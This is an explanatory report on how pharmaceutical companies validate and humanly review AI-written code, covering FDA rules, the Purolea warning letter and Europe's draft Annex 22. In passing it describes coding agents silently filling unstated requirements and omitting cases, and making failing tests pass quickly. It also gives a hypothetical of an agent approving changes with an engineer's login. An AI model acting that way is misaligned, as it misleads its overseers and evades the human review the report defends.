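# Human review of AI-generated code in validated and safety-critical environments

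## What validated software is and how its code is reviewed

GxP refers to the good-practice rules that govern medicines. The x stands for the activity, which can be manufacturing (GMP), clinical trials (GCP) or laboratory work (GLP). A patient who receives a vaccine usually cannot tell whether the vial spent a night at room temperature, so the rules require the manufacturer to control every step that could spoil the product and to keep records from which an inspector can reconstruct what happened. The rules protect patient safety, product quality and data integrity, meaning that people can trust the data behind a decision.

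Companies now use software for much of this control. Under the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the part of the EU manufacturing rules on computerised systems, they should validate the applications they use in regulated work. A system that replaces a manual task should not lower product quality or raise the overall risk of the process.

Validation means documented evidence that a system does what its intended use requires. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates it from verification, the narrower check that the output of a development phase meets that phase's requirements. If a specification says "flag above 80 °C" but its author meant 8 °C, a program that follows the specification passes verification and fails validation. The distinction comes from FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), which remains the fullest official account of how to review code.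 It is guidance written for medical devices, so it does not bind drug makers, but FDA says the principles apply to any software.

Software also has to stay validated. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which replaced one chapter of the older guidance, equates the validated state with a state of control throughout the software's life cycle. The 2025 draft revision of the European annex, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, uses the same term. PIC/S, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, is an association of medicines inspectorates that worked on the draft with EU inspectors. According to GMP Publishing, the European work plan schedules the amendment for the last quarter of 2026.

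Someone in the company must also have the power to refuse approval. In the United States, that is the quality unit. *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, gives the unit authority to approve or reject components, packaging, labelling and finished drugs, along with every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The unit also reviews production records and makes sure any errors are fully investigated. Source code is not on the list, but the unit has authority over a program through the specifications, procedures and records connected to it. In the EU, a named individual, the Qualified Person, certifies each batch before release.

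### One function, from requirement to release

Suppose a vaccine maker asks an AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to write a function for its warehouse system. The function reads the temperature log of each stored batch and flags any batch that was outside its permitted range for too long, say more than 30 minutes outside 2 to 8 °C. The agent returns sixty lines of code in a few minutes.

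The human work starts with the requirements. FDA holds that software cannot be validated without requirements written in advance, and it expects them to cover inputs, outputs, limits, defaults and what counts as an error. "Flag batches outside 2 to 8 °C" is incomplete. It doesn't specify whether two excursions of 20 minutes add up to 40, or whether a batch is fine, flagged or unknown if a sensor stops reporting for an hour. An agent will fill each gap with a plausible choice and may not mention that it did. The process owner, who is responsible for storage as a business process, has to settle these points with quality staff. Under the PIC/S draft, the company using the system must approve and own the requirements, even if a vendor wrote the first version. It must also justify alarm limits and delays against approved product specifications. The resulting record is an approved user requirements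 specification.

How much the software is checked depends on the harm a failure could do. A false flag leads to an investigation and perhaps a discarded batch, while failing to flag a bad batch can send degraded vaccine to patients. The risk also depends on whether a person reviews the results. FDA's 2026 guidance on device production generally classes software as high-risk if it judges a product acceptable with little or no human review, but not if it only collects data for someone to review. The same sixty lines of code should therefore get more scrutiny if unflagged batches ship automatically than if a person reads every temperature chart. The process owner assesses the risk with the system owner (who keeps the system available and its data secure), IT and quality staff. They document the assessment, and the European Commission wants the extent of validation to be based on it.

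Someone then reads the code. In ordinary software companies this happens in a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues inspect and comment on before anyone merges it into the product. The FDA describes a more formal version, in which reviewers compare the source code with the company's coding guidelines and the detailed design, examine its links to neighbouring modules, and document the procedure and the result. Reading the code can catch problems that no test triggers, such as a line that silently drops missing values.

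FDA also wants the reviewer to be independent, because self-validation is extremely difficult. When an agent writes the code, it is less obvious what counts as self-validation. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises findings by Duma and colleagues that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that the humans involved are often steering the agent rather than independently reviewing what it submitted. An engineer who has guided the agent through three attempts at the temperature function has helped design it, so on FDA's principle somebody else should review it.

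Drug law is less explicit about reading code than about the steps around it. The 2011 annex does not mention source code, but it calls for a formal assessment of quality at every life-cycle stage of custom-built systems, including programming. The American counterpart, eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, requires companies to check a system's input and output for accuracy, as often and as thoroughly as its complexity and reliability warrant, but does not mention reading the program. The detailed expectations for code review come from FDA's device guidance and, in practice, from the company's own procedures.

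Testing runs the function on known inputs and compares the outcome with a result set beforehand. For the vaccine function, the useful inputs are edge cases, such as 8.0 and 8.1 °C, 29 and 31 minutes, a log with an hour missing, and an empty file. PIC/S lists alarms, error handling, and boundary and negative tests among the areas to concentrate on. High code coverage is weak evidence that the function is complete because, as FDA points out, running all of a program's code does not show that all the necessary functions are present. If the agent never wrote code to handle a sensor that stops sending readings, the coverage figure will not reveal the omission.

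FDA wants testing to be independent of coding as well. When one agent writes both the function and its tests from the same sentence, both can contain the same misreading and every test can still pass. So a tester who did not build the function should set the expected results from the specification, and users should later try it on the real equipment. The record consists of the executed test scripts, their data and their pass or fail results. The European Commission also asks for a documented assessment of automated testing tools, but its annex has no equivalent provision for tools that write code.

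A traceability matrix links each requirement to its design, code and tests. FDA recommends checking the links in four ways:

- every element of the design exists in the code;
- every function in the code goes back to the design and the risk analysis;
- every test goes back to them too;
- every test goes to the code it exercises.

The backward links matter most when an agent writes the code. Suppose it added a step that averages out short temperature spikes, as many monitoring programs do. Tests of the stated requirements might all pass, but no requirement covers that step, and its code would not trace back to anything in the design. Neither FDA nor PIC/S assigns the traceability matrix to a particular role. Software can assemble most of it, but deciding whether a test really exercises the requirement listed beside it takes judgement.

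Suppose one test fails because the function counts an hour without sensor data as an hour in range. FDA expects the company to log, classify, review and resolve such errors before release, with procedures that name who is responsible. The code or the test may be wrong, or the requirement may not cover the case. An agent can make the test pass within seconds in any of these cases, so someone who knows what an hour without data means for a vaccine first has to decide which problem it is. The decision goes into a deviation report. For significant deviations, PIC/S would also have the company look for the root cause and verify that its correction worked.

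Approval for use comes next. The PIC/S draft calls for the company to finish and report validation before the system goes live. It allows conditional approval with some points still open if a documented assessment shows that they do not affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity, and the validation report states the condition. This approval covers only the software. The Qualified Person in Europe, or the quality unit in the United States, still decides on each batch of vaccine and relies on the function in doing so.

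Most of the function's life comes after that point, and historically much of the danger has too. Of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, FDA attributed 242 to software failures, and 192 of those (79%) to defects introduced by changes made after the product's first release. The numbers are old and concern devices, but they help explain why regulators take even a one-line edit seriously. If the company adds a frozen vaccine and the agent rewrites the function to accept a range for each product, people must repeat much of the work described above, even if the rewrite took two minutes. FDA expects an analysis of the effect on the whole system and regression testing, which means rerunning tests that the program passed before. People must update the specification first, approve the change under a defined procedure, and file a change record with the new results. The European Commission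 also calls for periodic evaluations to confirm that the system remains valid.

### AI that writes code and AI that runs in the process

In this example, the AI's part ends when the code is finished. The function is then a fixed set of instructions that produces the same answer whenever it is given the same temperature log, so a test result remains good evidence until somebody changes the code or something it depends on. The agent, however, may return different code if it is given the same request again. The test results therefore apply only to the version that people tested, and the agent's good record with past functions does not validate the next one it writes.

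A company could instead drop the function and send each batch's log to a language model, asking whether the batch is fit for use. The model would then work inside the process and generate a new answer every time. EY's *AI validation in pharma*, a consultancy's account, explains why the usual method fits this badly. A fixed input no longer has one predefined output, so testers must define a range of acceptable answers and content that must never appear. Testing before launch is also not enough. *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2025) describes an industry guide that adds performance indicators, monitoring on live data, and change management for the model.

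People often confuse the two cases, and much of the regulatory argument about AI concerns only models in operation. For example, a European draft would keep ChatGPT-class systems out of critical manufacturing decisions, though PharmTech (2026) reports that regulators are reconsidering this. Whether a company may use such a model to write an ordinary function, and then validate the function, is a separate question.

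### Review hours, accountability and the bottleneck

A company can save time by delegating testing to a supplier or an AI agent, but it remains accountable for the result, including a spoiled batch. FDA holds the device manufacturer ultimately responsible regardless of how tasks are divided or contracted out, and PIC/S calls the company using a system "fully accountable" even when a vendor supplies the validation documents. FDA has also used a warning letter to a drug maker to enforce the duty to review AI output.

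US drug regulations already allow a small saving of hours in this way. A short list of manufacturing operations normally requires one person to act and another to check. Under 21 CFR § 211.68, automated equipment can perform these operations if one person checks that it did so properly, which reduces the number of people needed from two to one.

What automation leaves to people is the remaining review effort. It has four parts:

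- **Checking:** reading code, examining test results and following traces.
- **Deciding:** settling limits, risks and the meaning of a failed test.
- **Approving:** signing requirements, validation reports and changes.
- **Keeping evidence:** producing and preserving the records. Where these are electronic, eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires controls that ensure their authenticity and integrity.

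Checking grows with the amount of code, deciding with the number of gaps and failures, approving with the number of changes, and record-keeping with all three. Triage ranks code by risk so that people read the riskiest part first or read only that part. It mainly reduces checking.

Writing code faster moves the bottleneck to human validation. In a hypothetical case where a function takes 10 hours to write and 30 hours of human work to validate, an agent that writes it in one hour shortens the job from 40 hours to 31. If the team then requests ten functions instead of one, its reviewers have 300 hours of work and no more time than before.

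AI-generated code is already straining code review in general software development. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites a figure from GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. It also cites Faros AI, an analytics vendor, which found that median time in review was 441.5% higher during organisations' periods of highest AI adoption than during their periods of lowest adoption, and that merges without any review were 31.3% higher. The second figure may overstate the problem, because pull-request records don't capture reviews done in conversation with an agent. Individual reviews also seem to take more effort. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds over AI-generated code than over human-written code.

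Adding AI reviewers has not clearly shortened the review queue. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found no correlation between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up. The developers who struggle most may be the ones who turn to AI review, so this does not show that the tools are useless. Of those asked how their reviewing had changed, 71% said it had shifted towards design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem, which in the vaccine example is the question about the silent sensor. These studies did not cover GxP work. Each change there needs more approvals and records, so a queue would probably form sooner.

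*The End of Code Review* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same pressure, arguing that human review is now redundant and agents should take over verification. It claims that agents can meet every stated goal of review at lower cost, including finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware. The paper may well be right about defects, but Treude and Baltes count two further roles of a pull request, which are to record why a change was made and who proposed and approved it. A drug company needs both records when an inspector asks. Regulated companies will find it harder to dismiss the paper's other argument, that mandatory review by people who lack the time for it creates an appearance of assurance. A signature under sixty lines that nobody read would complete the record without protecting patients.

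## The FDA warning letter on unreviewed AI output

In the autumn of 2025, FDA investigators visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a drug company in Livonia, Michigan, that makes homeopathic products. The company had let AI agents write its core manufacturing documents and had not reviewed them. FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April 2026, has a passage headed "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing". A warning letter is formal notice of violations that FDA believes it has found, and the company has 15 working days to respond. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), FDA's earlier letters involving AI dealt with whether an AI product was itself a medical device. Here, FDA objected to how a company used AI in its own manufacturing and quality work.

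Purolea's AI agents had written procedures, specifications that set the limits a drug must meet, and master production records, which are the standard instructions that a company copies to make the record for each batch. FDA accepted that AI can help to draft such documents but objected that the company had not checked whether they were accurate and met the manufacturing rules. It called this a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. The letter identifies no particular mistake in the documents, so the missing review was evidently a violation in itself.

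The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, meaning evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product within its specifications. The company replied that it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it. FDA treated this as overreliance on AI and cited § 211.100. In the eCFR, that section calls for written procedures "designed to assure" a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. It never uses the word validation, but someone trained in the field knows that FDA interprets it as requiring validation. Reviewing everything the agent wrote might not have exposed the gap, because the agent had apparently written nothing about validation. AI-written code can also omit a necessary case, such as the sensor that stops reporting in the vaccine warehouse, and a reviewer will notice the omission only if they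 know from another source that the code should handle that case.

Purolea had already stopped making drugs, so FDA's main instruction on AI applies if the company resumes production. If it then uses AI to help with good manufacturing practice, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". FDA based this on the part of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that treats a drug as adulterated if its manufacture does not follow good practice, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

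### How far the letter reaches

Nothing in the letter concerns software. Read broadly, "any output" from an agent that helps with manufacturing practice would include a function that checks vaccine storage temperatures. But the examples FDA gave are procedures and specifications, and § 211.22(c) covers only those. On the narrower reading, the quality unit must approve the requirement that batches stay between 2 and 8 °C, while the company's own procedures determine who reads the sixty lines of code that implement it. A cautious company will probably assume the broader reading.

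Purolea is also a poor test case for how little review is enough. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the building. The company released products without testing them for microbial contamination, relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that they were reliable, and sold unapproved drugs for shingles and genital herpes. Its quality unit had not ensured that someone reviewed batch records before release. The case therefore doesn't show how FDA would judge a company that has a working quality unit but closely reads only the riskiest half of its AI output. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the lawyer Kalie Richardson, whose impression was that nobody at Purolea knew enough to recognise when the AI was wrong.

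The letter creates no new law. *Won't Get Fooled Again*, by lawyers at Arnall Golden Gregory, points out that FDA has no provision on AI use to cite, so it has to rely on the underlying manufacturing rules. James Boiani, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, told BioSpace that he considers the case a traditional action over missing quality oversight, except that software had replaced the people. Global Key Solutions' *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026) examined five FDA documents that referred to AI, including warning letters and inspection reports. All five also cited more serious and better-established violations.

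### The checks that US drug rules give to people

The manufacturing rules for finished drugs are in Part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rules, many of which date from 1978, generally assign checks to a person or a department.

In the vaccine example, § 211.142 requires a written warehousing procedure that covers storage temperature, and the quality unit must approve it because it affects the vaccine's quality. If an agent drafts the procedure, or proposes raising the permitted time out of range from 30 minutes to 45, someone in the quality unit has to approve the new text. The unit's own responsibilities must also be in writing under § 211.22(d). For production procedures, § 211.100(a) requires the department concerned to draft, review and approve each procedure and every change to it, and the quality unit to review and approve them as well. This would apply if the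 company also used the function to monitor bulk vaccine waiting to go into vials.

Section 211.186(a) requires one person to prepare, date and sign each master production record, and a second person to independently check, date and sign it. If the vaccine's master record contains the storage limits, both people must sign for those limits even when an agent wrote the draft. FDA did not cite this paragraph against Purolea, although master records were among the documents the agents had written.

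Before the company releases a batch, eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the quality unit to review and approve all production and control records for it. The word "all" appears to rule out reviewing only a sample of the records, though the rule does not specify how closely anyone must read each one. The company must also investigate any unexplained discrepancy and extend the investigation to other batches that may be associated with it. If a reviewer notices that a refrigerator stood at 12 °C for three hours and the function raised no flag, the company must do more than reject that batch. It must also investigate others that the same defect may have let through, including any it has already shipped. A tired person might overlook one temperature chart, but a defective function repeats its error on every chart of the same kind, which is a good reason to review the function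 carefully before anyone relies on it.

Section 211.208 also applies if the refrigerator broke down. When an equipment failure leaves doubt about how a product was stored, the company may salvage the product only if laboratory tests show that it still meets its standards and an inspection of the premises shows that storage conditions were not improper. The function can raise that doubt, but its output can't replace either kind of evidence.

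Laboratory tests also require two people. Under § 211.194(a)(7) and (8), the person who performs a test initials or signs the record, and a second person signs to show that they reviewed the original records for accuracy, completeness and compliance with standards. In the vaccine example, this requirement would cover a potency test on the suspect batch, but not the warehouse's temperature log.

### When a computer may replace one of two people

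Section 211.68 covers automated equipment. In 1995, FDA amended paragraph (b) to tie input and output checks to a system's complexity and reliability, and the eCFR's August 2026 text keeps that link. Of the provisions discussed here, it gives the clearest support for adjusting human checks to risk. The vaccine maker could compare the function's flags with the raw temperature logs daily at first, then monthly after a long run without errors. If the agent rewrote the function, daily checks should resume because the new version would have no error-free record.

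Paragraph (b) offers less help to a company that wants to skip reading AI-written code. The reliability that matters is that of the system in use, here the warehouse function, not the agent. The required checks cover data entering and leaving the system, so light checking of output does not replace a code review that the company's procedures call for. The paragraph also requires controls so that only authorised personnel can change master production records and other records. An agent with write access to those records would presumably need a control that holds its changes until an authorised person accepts them.

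Paragraph (c), which lets automated equipment replace one of two people if the other checks its work, covers five kinds of operation:

- weighing, measuring or subdividing ingredients;
- adding ingredients to a batch;
- calculating yield;
- cleaning and maintaining major equipment;
- carrying out a significant step that the batch record must document.

The vaccine function could fall under the last of these, since batch records cover significant steps in holding a product as well as making it. If the company treats temperature monitoring as a significant step, the batch record has to identify the person who checked the function's work. The list does not include master production records or laboratory records, so those still need two people. It also does not include writing or reviewing software.

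When FDA was preparing to add paragraph (c) in 2008, manufacturers asked it to relax human checks further. FDA explained what it thinks these checks are for in its replies, published in the Federal Register (2008), the US government's official journal. One commenter argued that validated systems with real-time alarms should need no human verification. FDA disagreed because someone still has to confirm that the system is operating as planned and watch for abnormalities. Another commenter argued that validation is an independent check, and a more reliable one than a person watching, so a person should only have to confirm that the equipment's validation was still in order. FDA rejected this because it would not check how the equipment had performed.

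The agency also refused to let equipment both perform a step and check it. One commenter asked FDA to accept checks by a system that scans bar codes to confirm that a worker has the right ingredient. FDA conceded that such systems might be possible but kept the rule. These exchanges concerned manufacturing steps, but if FDA applied the same reasoning to software, one agent's approval of another agent's code would not be enough on its own.

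Two commenters wanted laboratory records added to the list. FDA declined because a person typically starts an automated test and makes sure that the equipment works properly. That person is the first of the two and the reviewer is the second, so the equipment has not replaced either.

FDA was more flexible about how people check. It did not expect anyone to witness each addition of an ingredient in a continuous process if the company had a suitable system of oversight. It also revised its proposed wording after some commenters suggested that manufacturers might think they had to repeat the machine's work in detail. The final rule requires one person to check that the equipment "properly performed the operation", and FDA explained that this will not normally mean redoing all the calculations by hand. Manufacturers decide how often and how closely to check, depending on the system and its controls.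 For the vaccine function, nobody would have to add up every batch's minutes out of range, but someone would have to confirm at suitable intervals that the function still flags the batches it should.

### Who may sign

When a company keeps these records electronically, its signatures must follow eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), known as Part 11. An electronic signature is one that an individual executes, adopts or authorises as the legally binding equivalent of their handwritten signature. It must be unique to that individual, and the company must verify the person's identity before assigning it. Signatures that meet these rules can replace the full handwritten signatures that § 211.186 requires on master records.

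An AI agent therefore cannot sign as the reviewer of a function. Part 11 restricts the use of a signature to its genuine owner, so the word "authorises" does not let a manager delegate signing to an agent. An engineer who gave an agent their login so that it could approve changes overnight would break that rule. The company must also have written policies that hold individuals accountable for what they do under their signatures.

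Each signed record has to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. When an agent writes the code, the engineer who steered it can sign as author and a colleague as reviewer, so an inspector can see whether the same person did both.

Part 11 does much less to ensure that the signer has read anything. In one continuous session, the first signature requires two components, such as an identification code and a password, but later signatures require only one. A reviewer could approve forty changes in five minutes without breaking the signature rules, and the record would show an approval every seven or eight seconds. Lawyers at Dechert, in Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026), advise companies to keep audit trails showing that reviewers actively find and resolve gaps in AI-generated content. For the temperature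 function, such a trail might contain a reviewer's question about missing sensor data, the corrected code and the new test result. Part 11 does not require this much detail, but it would be far better evidence of a real review than a signature alone.

### How much review "any output" requires

Companies wanted clearer rules before the Purolea letter. *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that in December 2025 experts asked FDA to explain how it would regulate AI that a company uses to develop or make a product but that is not part of the product. The letter's requirement that people review "any output or recommendations" is broad, but it does not specify how thorough the review must be.

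Michael Davis, then acting director of FDA's drug centre, later said in a statement that an expert from the quality unit must review, clear and authorise any AI output "before it can be acted upon", according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). He added that FDA would treat over-reliance on AI as a violation. His review requirement was stricter than the letter's, which asked for an authorised person without mentioning expertise and did not explicitly require review before the company acts on the output. Davis's statement has no more legal force than the letter, but he can influence enforcement. He became the centre's permanent director on 8 September, according to RAPS (2026), the professional society for regulatory affairs.

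The word "expert" is hard to apply to code. A member of the quality unit may know the manufacturing rules well but be unable to judge sixty lines of Python. An independent engineer could review the code, and the quality unit could clear it based on that documented review. Neither the letter nor Davis's statement addresses whether this would be enough.

The law firm DLA Piper reads the requirement strictly. Its *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) concludes that people must oversee, review and approve all AI-generated output, and that FDA regards failure to do so as a violation. It recommends clear instructions on how, when and where staff should document each review, and warns that the same compliance risks exist in other GxP work.

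In a *National Law Review* article, the law firm Epstein Becker Green argues for a standard under which people review less as the tool's validated reliability grows. The firm is particularly concerned that quality staff who could be held responsible for a violation have good reason not to cut back their review, so without a clear standard companies may gain little from better tools. It suggests that the FDA could also assess AI tools itself, perhaps through a voluntary programme, which might be more efficient than having every manufacturer validate the same tool separately.

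Section 211.68(b) gives this argument some support, although neither the firm nor FDA's letter cites it. If an agent's draft counts as output from a computer system, the rule bases the amount of checking on the system's reliability, but also on its complexity, and a large language model is extremely complex. In its 2008 replies, FDA accepted lighter checks on reliable equipment but refused to let validation replace them entirely. The quality unit would still have to approve every relevant specification and procedure, so better tools might shorten each review but would not reduce the number of approvals.

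Reducing review as tools improve also raises a safety concern. In *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, O'Connell warns that increasingly reliable systems may be harder to manage because rare but critical flaws slip through unnoticed. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 functions and one in ten has a serious defect. A reviewer who catches 90% of the defects misses 10. If the agent improves until only one function in a thousand is defective, the reviewer may stop expecting to find anything and catch a defect only 20% of the time, missing 0.8 defects on average. In this invented example, patients are much safer, but almost all of the improvement comes from the agent, and review adds very little. The reviewer's time might be better spent on functions whose failure could harm patients. Under Davis's statement, however, a company that left the other functions unreviewed would risk a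 violation.

Tala Fakhouri worked on AI policy in FDA's drug division until 2025 and is now at Parexel, which runs clinical trials for drug makers. She thinks companies already interpret the agency's guidance too conservatively. In an interview with Trang (2026), *A former AI regulator, now in industry, says biopharma is reading FDA's guidance wrong*, she discussed a large drug company that tried to apply FDA's 2002 software guidance to the use of Claude, Anthropic's language model, for translating code from one programming language to another. Under the older approach, companies would take screenshots of every click to document their method. Fakhouri called this way of validating Claude "insane", because a generative model does not reliably repeat its answers. She said legal teams often recommend it anyway, just in case. FDA's device centre has since adopted a risk-based approach to software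 testing, but its drug division has not.

Fakhouri's example concerns code directly, and the company can avoid part of the difficulty by validating the translated program instead of Claude. It can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and investigate every difference. Claude's reliability becomes the central question only if the company wants to skip some of those checks because it trusts Claude.

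FDA has not applied a single standard to every use of AI. According to Pink Sheet's *AI In Drug Development*, agency officials have said AI models may run without any human element in some limited contexts. Those officials were discussing drug development, while Davis was speaking about manufacturing. Vernessa Pollard, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told BioSpace in July 2026 that she expected FDA guidance on AI in manufacturing within one to two years. Until that guidance appears, the vaccine maker's safest course is to have the quality unit clear everything an agent writes for regulated use and to document why some of it is reviewed more closely than the rest.

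## Europe's draft rules on AI in drug manufacturing

FDA judged Purolea's use of AI under manufacturing rules that don't mention AI, whereas European regulators have drafted a text specifically about it. PIC/S's six-page *Annex 22* would be added to the EU's manufacturing rules, which already include Annex 11 on computerised systems. PIC/S worked on the draft with inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU and coordinates inspections. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and also covered a revision of Annex 11.

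### Which models the draft allows

Annex 22 applies to AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Inspecting filled vaccine vials for cracks and particles would be one example. The models must be static, so they stop learning once in use, and deterministic, so identical inputs always produce identical outputs. Models that don't meet both requirements "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft explicitly excludes generative AI and large language models from these applications too.

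A company may still use a language model for non-critical work if qualified and trained people are always responsible for ensuring that its output suits the intended use. PIC/S calls this human-in-the-loop.

For the models it allows, the draft requires less human review than its reputation suggests. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* summarises the annex as providing for human review "when necessary". If the vaccine maker fully tests a static inspection model, the draft does not require anyone to look at each vial the model accepts.

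People do most of their work before the model goes into use. An expert in the process is responsible for the description of the model's intended use and for the acceptance criteria, and the company must approve both before testing starts. A reviewer also checks which features of the data drove the model's decisions. For example, a model might score well in testing because the defective vials were photographed under a different lamp, and a reviewer who saw that it was responding to the lighting would have good reason to reject the result. Once the model is running, the company monitors its performance and checks that the incoming data still resemble the test data.

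### Testing the model less and monitoring people more

Clause 3.3 covers models that give input to a person's decision. If the company has reduced its testing of such a model, it should include the person's responsibility in the description of intended use and monitor that person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 adds that the company should keep records of the review. People may have to review or test every output under a written procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company tested the model.

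The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes these clauses as a trade in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. He thinks the human half is harder, since few teams are used to proving that someone's reviews are consistent, whereas testing software is familiar work.

Using human review to reduce testing can also take more time overall, because testing is mostly done once, while people must review every output for as long as the model is in use. Suppose a company saves 300 hours of testing on a model that classifies temperature alarms, and people then spend three minutes checking each classification. The checks will use up the saved time after 6,000 alarms, not counting the time spent monitoring the reviewers.

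The draft does not explain how to monitor a reviewer. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, proposes testing whether people can find specific kinds of error, such as a fabricated reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. He bases this on a test from sterile manufacturing in which operators run the whole filling process with a nutrient medium in place of the drug. If microbes grow, the people and the equipment fail together. Drapeau would likewise qualify a particular person to use a specific version of a system for a specific task, and reassess them when any of these changes.

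His method would work well for code. A company could plant known defects in AI-written functions, such as a line that silently drops missing temperatures, and count how many each reviewer finds. This would be much better evidence of a reviewer's ability than a training certificate. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from the international trade association for drug makers, warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result without checking it thoroughly. IFPMA suspects that the human-like output of language models makes this bias more common, and recommends training reviewers and making their responsibility clear. But a well-trained reviewer who knows they are responsible can still miss most of the planted defects.

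Reviewing each output separately can also miss a pattern of errors. Bhandari describes a classifier that systematically underrated deviations at one site, although each rating looked reasonable to the people approving it.

### "Undecided" cases as a form of triage

Clause 9.2 calls for a threshold so that a model makes predictions only when suitable. If the model's confidence score is very low, the company should consider having it mark the case "undecided". The draft doesn't specify what happens to undecided cases, but Bhandari assumes that they go to a person, and there is no obvious alternative. People would then review the cases with the lowest confidence scores, while the rest would pass without individual review. The draft permits this triage even in critical applications.

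Suppose the vaccine maker fills 100,000 vials, of which 1,000 are defective, and its inspectors currently find 900 of those. A model rejects 900 of the defective vials, accepts 40 and marks 60 as undecided. It also marks 1,940 good vials as undecided, so the inspectors examine 2,000 vials instead of 100,000. If they still catch 90% of the defects they see, they find 54 of the 60, and missed defects fall from 100 to 46.

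Even with these favourable invented figures, 40 of the 46 missed defects never reached a person. A stricter threshold would send some of them to the inspectors, along with many more good vials, but it would not help with a crack that the model classifies as a reflection with very high confidence. Clause 10.3 offers some protection by requiring the company to monitor the model's performance regularly. The company can't work out how many defects the model misses without checking some of the vials the model accepted, so triage still requires sampling.

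The arrangement also depends on confidence scores that reflect how often the classifier is right. If it is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Drapeau points out that a language model's probabilities describe which words are likely to come next, so a fluent falsehood can score highly. An engineer who reads only the functions a coding agent marks as low-confidence would therefore be relying on a much weaker signal than the vial inspectors do.

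Before using its inspection model, the vaccine maker would have to satisfy clause 4.3, which requires acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The company would therefore need to know how well its people perform now, and Drapeau believes most companies have never measured this. IFPMA complains that regulators may hold digital tools to a higher standard than people, and acknowledges that setting the same standard would mean measuring human performance.

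To get a baseline, the vaccine maker could slip vials with known defects into ordinary shifts and record how many the inspectors reject, along with how many good vials they reject by mistake. It would need many defective vials to measure the detection rate precisely. If inspectors find 180 of 200, the rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a model that finds 182 has not clearly done better. The draft also calls for enough test data in each relevant subgroup. With only 20 vials with hairline cracks, the margin at the same detection rate would be about 13 points.

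Clause 4.3 does not specify how to count undecided cases. If the inspectors' true rate were 92%, the model in the example would fall short on its own, at 90%, but would exceed 92% with the inspectors' help. The clause sets the criteria for "a model", which suggests that the model must pass alone. A company that wants to use triage would have good reason to argue for measuring the model and inspectors together, since together they protect the patient.

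### Whether the draft covers AI that only writes code

In the warehouse example, a language model writes sixty lines of code and has no further role in the system. Annex 22 does not mention this use of AI, so a company has to infer from its scope whether the ban on generative AI applies.

Annex 22 doesn't apply to the finished function on the more natural reading, and Annex 11 does. Annex 22 supplements Annex 11 for systems "in which AI models are embedded", and the warehouse system has none. It covers models that acquired their functionality from training data "rather than being explicitly programmed", while the function is an explicit program whether a person or an AI wrote it. Many of the annex's clauses would also make little sense for a coding tool. For example, a company cannot monitor live data for drift if the model never receives any.

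The opposite reading starts from the statement that language models should not be used in critical applications. Flagging spoiled vaccine is a critical application, and a company that has a language model write the function has used the model for it in the ordinary sense. If the model gets the storage limits wrong, the error can reach patients through the code just as it could through a live answer. On this view, the ban should still apply when a company has the model write a program rather than assess the vaccine directly.

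The draft doesn't define "direct impact", and much depends on what it means. A coding mistake harms a patient only if it gets past the tests, the code reviewer and the person who approves the system, so the model's impact seems indirect. If that makes writing the function a non-critical use, the human-in-the-loop provision applies, and a qualified person is responsible for ensuring that the code suits its purpose. The provision doesn't require that person to read every line, so reading the risky parts carefully and testing the rest well might satisfy it. Companies could do this without much extra work because Annex 11 already calls for most of the evidence.

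Some uses of coding agents would be harder to keep outside the ban. If the company lets an agent rewrite the function overnight whenever a sensor fails, the agent becomes part of how the warehouse operates, and an inspector is unlikely to exempt it because it acts by editing code. Drapeau notes that the word "agent" never appears in the draft, so a company has to classify each agent by whether it is generative, adapts during use or may act differently on the same input.

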